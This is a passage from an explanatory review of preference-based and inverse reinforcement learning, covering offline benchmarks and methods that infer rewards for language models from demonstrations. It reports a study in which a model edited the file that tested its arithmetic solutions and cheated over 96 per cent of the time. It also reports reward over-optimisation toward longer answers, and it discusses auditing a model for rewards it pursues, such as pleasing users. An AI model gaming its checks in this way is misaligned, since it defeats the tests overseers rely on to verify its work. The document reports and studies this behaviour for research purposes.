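They also ran IPL with its default settings but tuned most of the other methods. Tuning might have helped IPL, though IPL would have needed a large improvement to match LiRE or VOTP.

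### Recordings that don't give the answer away

A policy trained on a wrong reward can still do well if the recorded behaviour is good and the policy learner stays close to it. In 2023, Li and colleagues called this the "survival instinct" of offline reinforcement learning. This effect makes many benchmarks a poor test of preference learning, because a method can score well without learning much from the preference labels.

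*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) therefore used MetaWorld recordings on which training with random or constant rewards fails. A script labelled the pairs, marking a tie when the true rewards were close. The table shows average success rates (%) over eight tasks.

| Method | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| APPO | 54 | 56 |
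| Plain reward model | 49 | 51 |
| Preference Transformer | 41 | 39 |
| IPL | 24 | 30 |
| DPPO | 15 | 16 |
| True reward | 86 | 86 |

This is the strongest evidence against IPL, since the labels matter here and there are hundreds of them. IPL beat the plain reward model on three of the eight tasks but lost heavily on most of the others. With 500 labels, IPL opened a drawer in 19 per cent of attempts, against 98 per cent for the reward model. In the original tests, with the same number of labels for the same task, the two were almost level at 62 and 66 per cent. But a quarter of the recordings in those tests came from a policy that could already open the drawer, with noise added to its actions.

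One possible weakness of IPL is that it fits preferences only on labelled pairs. APPO, Kang and Oh's own method, can also learn from unlabelled pairs. Like IPL, it turns a Q-function into rewards with the inverse Bellman operator, but it first fits an explicit reward model, then trains the Q-function so that its implied rewards agree with that model about the difference between any two segments. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using unlabelled pairs, because APPO also deliberately lowers its estimates for actions outside the recordings. And the approach can fail badly when the reward model has only ten labels to learn from, as in Luu's hopper and walker tests.

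Kang and Oh summarise their results by average rank, which puts IPL slightly ahead of Preference Transformer (3.06 against 3.13), even though IPL's average success rate is 9 to 17 points lower. Average rank doesn't reflect how far one method trails another, and IPL trailed by a wide margin in several comparisons.

### Reading the tables

P-IQL is easy to confuse with IPL, but a P-IQL score is not a result for IPL, whichever paper the table cites. P-IQL is a preference-based version of Implicit Q-Learning with an explicit reward model, like the plain reward model in the original IPL tests. Luu and colleagues credit it to the CPL paper. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, credit it to Hejna and Sadigh's IPL paper, although they correctly describe it as learning a reward first.

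Cho and colleagues don't test IPL, but their results bear on whether a reward model is needed. They compared methods on six MetaWorld tasks with four kinds of preference data. On each kind, P-IQL, which learns a reward model, had an average success rate 12 to 18 points higher than CPL, which doesn't. The labels should have suited CPL, because a script assigned them by estimated regret, which is how CPL assumes people judge segments. However, Cho and colleagues' own method also has no reward model, and it averaged higher than P-IQL on all four kinds. It takes into account which policy produced each segment instead of assuming that every segment came from an optimal policy.

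Some competing methods also use more data than IPL does. Besides ten human or scripted labels, VOTP uses 10,000 unlabelled pairs for the hopper and walker, and 50,000 for MetaWorld. It predicts their labels by comparing video clips and keeps the predictions with the highest confidence. IPL also uses unlabelled recordings, but it doesn't predict labels for them. Luu and colleagues trained a reward model on the predicted labels, though IPL could learn from them too. VOTP's lead is therefore mainly evidence for its way of producing labels, and little evidence for or against using a reward network.

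Scores in a table may also come from different experiments. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a diffusion model as the reward model and compares it with earlier methods on six locomotion sets. IPL has the lowest average, at 74, against 78 for Preference Transformer and 86 for the best version of the paper's own method. But IPL's hopper and walker scores match Hejna and Sadigh's after rounding, so they appear to be copied. If so, the methods may not have had the same labels or amount of tuning. Kang and Oh likewise took IPL's scores from Choi and colleagues' 2024 paper on LiRE, but ran the plain reward model themselves.

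The choice of policy learner can matter more than the choice of reward model. Pang and colleagues tested three offline learners with a plain reward model and the same crowd-sourced labels, and got average locomotion scores of 73, 52 and 46. Implicit Q-Learning, which most tests of IPL also use, scored highest.

Even the score for training on the true reward varies between papers. On the hopper recordings that include an expert, Hejna and Sadigh report 73.6, with a standard deviation of 41.5 across runs, so IPL's 74.5 looks as good as training on the true reward. Luu and colleagues also trained on the true reward, using the same recordings and learner, and got 104.5.

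None of these scores measures how well a method recovered the reward. Pang and colleagues' diffusion model averaged 65 on nine locomotion datasets with two labelled pairs, compared with 79 with 2,000. Two labels carry little information about a reward, so most of that 65 probably comes from the recordings and the policy learner. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a method that chooses which ten pairs to label. On a MetaWorld football task, training on the reward it learned led to a score of 45.4, compared with 44.0 for training on the true reward with its sign reversed.

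## Can rewards for language models be inferred from demonstrations?

For a language model, a demonstration is a prompt paired with a good answer written by a person or a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce these answers, which is behaviour cloning. Several groups have instead tried to infer a reward from the same answers, and most report that this produces better models than fine-tuning alone. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from learning what makes an answer good.

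### Writing as a decision problem

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) uses the same decision problem as the token-by-token account of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action adds its token to the end of the text, so the transitions are known and deterministic. The possible texts form a tree because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text.

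This removes some of the usual difficulties. The learner doesn't have to estimate transition probabilities, and one recorded next state is enough because no other is possible. But it also weakens the main argument for inferring a reward. In the two rooms, a reward was worth having because it could still apply after the levers were rewired. The transitions in text can't change, since adding "sat" to "the cat" always gives "the cat sat". A reward for language therefore has to be useful in other ways, such as on new prompts.

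The argument from compounding error is weaker too. A fine-tuned model learns to continue the expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 finding that models' next-token predictions become less certain the longer they generate from their own output, even if they predict real text well. A robot can learn through practice to steer back after a mistake, but a model that can only add tokens can't remove one. Wulfmeier and colleagues think this is why practice improved accuracy only a little in their tests. Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon have tried giving the model an extra token that deletes the previous one.

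Potential shaping does less harm here than in the two rooms. As with DPO, it obscures only how credit is divided among tokens. From a soft-optimal writer's behaviour, we could still infer how much better one complete answer is than another to the same prompt. AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards wouldn't settle the credit for each token, because it needs shared predecessors to link all the states. In a tree, two texts share a predecessor only if they differ in just their last token.

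In practice nobody observes the writer's probabilities, because a data set usually has only one answer per prompt. So the learner has to assume that what makes an answer to one prompt good also makes answers to other prompts good.

### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy IRL searches for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's answers most likely. For language models, the best policy is usually the one that maximises reward minus a β-weighted penalty for departing from a reference model π_ref. Zeng and colleagues point out in their tutorial on language models that fine-tuning maximises the same likelihood without requiring the policy to be the best one for some reward.

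If the reward can be any function of the prompt and answer, this requirement excludes nothing. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each half the time, and the expert chooses the first 80 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on enough demonstrations gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 1, IRL gives the first answer a reward log 4, or about 1.39, higher than the second's, and the best policy for that reward also has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

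The two methods give different results when the reward is restricted. For example, if the reward can depend only on an answer's politeness, and the expert's answer is more polite than the alternative, IRL will also favour polite answers to prompts that have no demonstrations. The reward will not capture anything else about the expert's answers.

IQ-Learn, which computes its reward from a Q-function, reduces to behaviour cloning without its penalty. Wulfmeier and colleagues make this explicit by writing its loss for each token as

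−log π(a|s) + λ (V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′))²

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second is IQ-Learn's squared penalty on the implicit reward, with weight λ. The bracket contains this reward because V(s) + log π(a|s) is the Q-value.

A language model computes a logit for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the soft-optimal policy. Wulfmeier and colleagues use the logits as Q-values. Adding 5 to every logit at one step changes neither the probabilities nor the fine-tuning loss, but it raises V(s) by 5 and so changes the implied rewards. The penalty determines the overall level of the logits at each step, which fine-tuning alone does not, and it links each token's Q-value to the value of what follows.

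The experiments compared IQ-Learn with fine-tuning on summarising, translation and school mathematics, using T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a PaLM 2 model. IQ-Learn gave small gains in task performance and larger gains in the variety of the answers. It also resisted overfitting on small data sets, where fine-tuning got worse as training went on. An update with offline IQ-Learn took 196 milliseconds on the smallest model, against 189 for fine-tuning, and 1,355 milliseconds on the largest T5 model, against 1,031. Generating fresh text during training at least doubled the time per update and mostly improved variety. GAIL, the adversarial method, was hard to keep stable and had to start from a fine-tuned T5 model.

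Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the implicit rewards correlated with answer quality. They had no true reward, so they used the standard automatic score for each task. The table shows rank correlations between that score and the total reward of the model's generated answers.

| Task | IQ-Learn | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
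| Mathematics (accuracy) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

IQ-Learn's rewards correlated consistently with the scores only when the training data included some of its own output. The first two scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a reward could correlate with them by detecting resemblance to the demonstrations. The correlation is weakest for mathematics, where the score depends only on the final number.

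### Training a reward model on demonstrations

Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains the language model on good answers but gives it no information about what is wrong with its own. Zeng and colleagues describe a simple way to add this information. The learner pairs each demonstration with an answer from the current language model, labels the demonstration as preferred, and trains a reward model on the pairs with the usual logistic loss. It then trains the language model to increase this reward, generates new answers, and repeats the process.

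The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that a language model marks out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, a rival method, uses the same kind of pairs but updates the policy directly, as DPO does. Its score reached 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after the second.

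The same reward model can also learn from real preference labels. In 2024, Chenliang Li and colleagues proposed AIHF, which fits one reward to both demonstrations and preferences by adding their likelihoods. In the tutorial's test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, AIHF averaged 72.6 per cent, against 71.2 per cent for a reward model trained on preferences alone. Nearly all of the gain was in reasoning questions (76.8 against 69.2 per cent), and AIHF did slightly worse on difficult chat questions.

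### A reward made of eight features

A neural reward model is hard to inspect, so *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward to eight features of an answer: its length, its helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another language model, and how much of it belongs to each of five automatically generated topics. The paper's method, PARED, trains a logistic classifier on these features, their squares and their pairwise products to tell the expert's answers from the model's. The reward is the classifier's log probability that the expert wrote the answer. PARED refits the classifier as the model changes.

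This is close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. The classifier can do no better than chance if and only if the expert and the model have the same averages for all 44 of these quantities.

The "expert" in the main experiment was GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. The learner was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already trained to follow instructions. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a separate reward for each audience but trained one policy, which was told which audience it was answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed. The table gives win rates excluding ties, along with results for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

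| Method | Qwen, no fine-tuning first | Qwen, after fine-tuning | Gemma, no fine-tuning first | Gemma, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | – | 79.0% | – | 50.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Helpfulness plus harmlessness | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |

PARED further improved Qwen using demonstrations that the model had already trained on. Its lead over DPO is less certain, since the 95 per cent intervals overlap (83.0 to 88.2 against 78.9 to 84.7) and don't include the variation between training runs. PARED without prior fine-tuning did worse than fine-tuning alone.

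The last row tests whether the inferred reward is needed. It uses the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, instead of learning from the demonstrations how to weigh them. This did 12 points worse than PARED on Qwen after fine-tuning but 14 points better on Gemma, so the evidence for inferring the weights comes from only one of the two models.

With only 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning Qwen gave a win rate of 57.9 per cent, while PARED reached 64.6 per cent without fine-tuning and 65.5 per cent with it. One would hope that a simple reward helps when there are so few demonstrations, because it has few weights to learn.

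### Exploiting length

Wiliński and colleagues also ran PARED with the classifier frozen after its first fit. The frozen reward gave higher scores to longer answers, and the model's average answer grew during training from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated a demonstration above one of the model's answers just 8 per cent of the time, yet the model's win rate was only 58.1 per cent. The same over-optimisation occurs with preference-trained reward models.

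Refitting the classifier largely stopped the model's answers from growing longer. Once the model's answers are longer than the expert's, greater length is evidence that an answer came from the model, so refitting lowers the weight on length. With refitting, the average answer grew only from 553 to 648 tokens. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the refitted version's answers 84.2 per cent of the time.

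Removing length from the features worked about as well. Without it, PARED won 84.6 per cent of comparisons whether or not the model had been fine-tuned first, and freezing the classifier made little difference. So the finding that PARED needs fine-tuning first depends on including length, which may have hurt performance more than it helped.

It is also unclear why PARED improves a fine-tuned model. PARED is supposed to match the features of the model's answers to those of the expert's demonstrations, but on Qwen the overall distance between them roughly tripled during this stage, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even as the answers got better in the judge's view. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's preferences for style and length may explain part of the gain.

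### Recognising the author

A classifier that separates an expert's answers from a model's may learn only to recognise who wrote them. In PARED's initial scores for a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, a random demonstration scored higher than a random answer from that model about 87 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with instructions about the audience and one without, the figure fell to 68 per cent. Much of the original difference therefore seems to have come from which model wrote the answers.

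Best-of-16 selection is a harder test because one model writes all the candidates. GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared the one with the highest reward to another chosen at random. The highest-reward answer won 58.2 per cent of the time, though for adults the win rate was within the range of chance. The candidates were often so similar that there was little to choose between them.

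Sun and van der Schaar tried to avoid the problem in 2024 with a method called Inverse-RLignment. As Wiliński and colleagues describe it, the classifier compares a model's answers from before and after fine-tuning, and is never given the demonstrations. Both sets of answers come from nearly the same model, so they differ mainly in what fine-tuning taught. Sun and van der Schaar kept the resulting reward fixed and used it to choose among the fine-tuned model's answers. The drawback is that the reward can reflect only those qualities of the expert that the model has already picked up from fine-tuning.

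### When the expert doesn't show the working

Models often reason at length before they answer, but demonstrations usually contain only the answer. The likelihood of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and this sum has too many terms to compute. IRL avoids the sum because it can estimate the learner's gradient from the expert's and the model's answers, without scoring the reasoning.

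Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use this in their method, RARO. One language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic reads the policy's answer alongside an expert's, reasons about them, and either tries to identify the expert's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer and the policy for having its answer mistaken for the expert's, with a partial reward for a tie. Two correct answers to an arithmetic problem may be identical, and without the option of a tie the critic would have to guess, making the policy's reward random.

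The tasks were Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), a broad set of mathematics problems, and poetry. The table gives accuracy for the first two and, for poetry, the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than a human expert's.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
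| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, RARO did almost as well as training with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right. Its model learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack. When Cai and colleagues let it reason for 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048, its accuracy rose to 61.3 per cent, while the fine-tuned model did not improve with more tokens.

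These results are the best evidence that demonstrations contain information that fine-tuning does not extract. Checking an answer is easier than finding one, so a critic may learn to recognise a right answer before the policy can produce it. But removing either of two components from RARO eliminates all or nearly all of its advantage over fine-tuning. On the mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3 per cent with the full method and 35.7 per cent with fine-tuning. The score fell to 35.9 per cent without the critic's reasoning, and to 35.4 per cent without a store of old answers to keep the critic from forgetting.

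### Combining demonstrations with a verifier

When a task has a verifier, demonstrations can supply information that the verifier leaves out. VARL, a method from *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the verifier's score by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. An answer that fails the verifier gets zero reward, and one that passes gets the discriminator's estimate as its reward.

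The first task was fixing bugs in short programs. Reinforcement learning with the verifier alone raised accuracy but taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent with edits about as small as a human programmer's. Training with the discriminator alone produced small edits but no gain in accuracy, so the discriminator had learned the style of a good fix but not what makes one work. RARO's critic judged correctness much better, perhaps because it reasons first and has the expert's answer beside the model's.

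In a second test the verifier was deliberately flawed. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also edit the file that tested its solution. With standard fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, it cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. VARL cut this to 1 per cent and raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. Under VARL, cheating rose briefly early in training and then fell sharply. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator began to treat it as a sign that an output came from the model.

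That correction depends on the demonstrations being mostly honest and on giving the discriminator the right information. When Damani and colleagues trained VARL to write stories, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Training was more stable when the discriminator read only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. As with PARED, someone has to decide in advance which qualities of the expert's work matter.

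### Matching features without a reward

Jelassi and colleagues drop the learned reward altogether. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, samples several continuations of a text and passes them through a frozen copy of the original model. The copy's internal activations serve as a list of features, φ. The training signal for a sampled continuation ŷ is

2φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ)·(average φ of the other samples)

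where y is the expert's continuation. The first part favours samples that resemble the expert's, and the second discourages samples that resemble one another. If the expert's features are (1, 0) and three samples have (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), their signals are 1, 1 and 0. Once all three match the expert, each gets 0 and nothing pushes the model further.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on programming questions this way solved 54.8 per cent of test problems, compared with 48.3 per cent after fine-tuning and 53.5 per cent after reinforcement learning on unit tests. The method also beat fine-tuning on raw code without tests, by 54.8 to 50.4 per cent. The improvement over the starting model was similar at 3 and 7 billion parameters.

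If a penalty for departing from the reference model were added, the best policy would be the one for a reward that is linear in the features, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The method never computes the weights of that reward, so it leaves no reward to inspect or reuse. It still beats fine-tuning, so some of the benefit of other methods may come from comparing the model's own output with the expert's, whether or not this produces a reward.

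Of the studies described here, the one by Wulfmeier and colleagues comes from a leading laboratory, Google DeepMind. It reports experiments on T5 and PaLM 2 but does not describe how the company trains its products. The other groups trained models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Inferring what a trained model is pursuing

IRL can also treat a trained language model as the expert and infer a reward from its behaviour. If the inferred reward differs from the one its developers intended, something may have gone wrong in training. Jared Joselowitz and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models trained with human feedback. According to Wiliński and colleagues, Joselowitz's team used a maximum-margin method to fit a network that maps a language model's internal activations to a reward, then trained other models on that reward.

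An auditor of a language model has far better data than someone inferring a taxi driver's preferences from the routes he takes, because the auditor can try any prompt and, with access to the model, compute the exact probability of any answer. If the auditor also assumes that the trained model π is the best policy for some reward, under a penalty of strength β for departing from the model before training, π_ref, then DPO's formula for the implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), gives the reward of any answer up to a constant for each prompt.

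A wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred rewards, but a wrong reference model is a more serious error. Suppose training raised the probability of the first of two answers from 0.5 to 0.8, but the auditor uses a later version of the model as the reference, one that already gave that answer with probability 0.8. The auditor would then infer a reward difference of zero instead of 1.39β.

The formula also returns a reward for any model, including one whose training failed. If a bug made the model repeat itself, the inferred reward will be higher for repetitive text. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, since behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. Training a second model on the inferred reward doesn't show that this reward led to the original behaviour, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

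Two rewards can also agree on every prompt the auditor tries. If the accurate answer is always the one that pleases the user, a reward for accuracy and a reward for pleasing people fit the model's answers equally well, no matter how many such prompts the auditor uses. The auditor has to find prompts where the two rewards conflict, which is the language-model version of watching an expert in a second environment. The model must also behave in the audit as it does elsewhere.

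An auditor can draw firmer conclusions by testing a particular reward. If the developers say which reward they used, the auditor can check whether training moved the model towards answers that score highly on it. If training clearly moved the model towards lower-scoring answers, either the model is not maximising that reward on those prompts or the training went wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because other rewards would have passed the same test.
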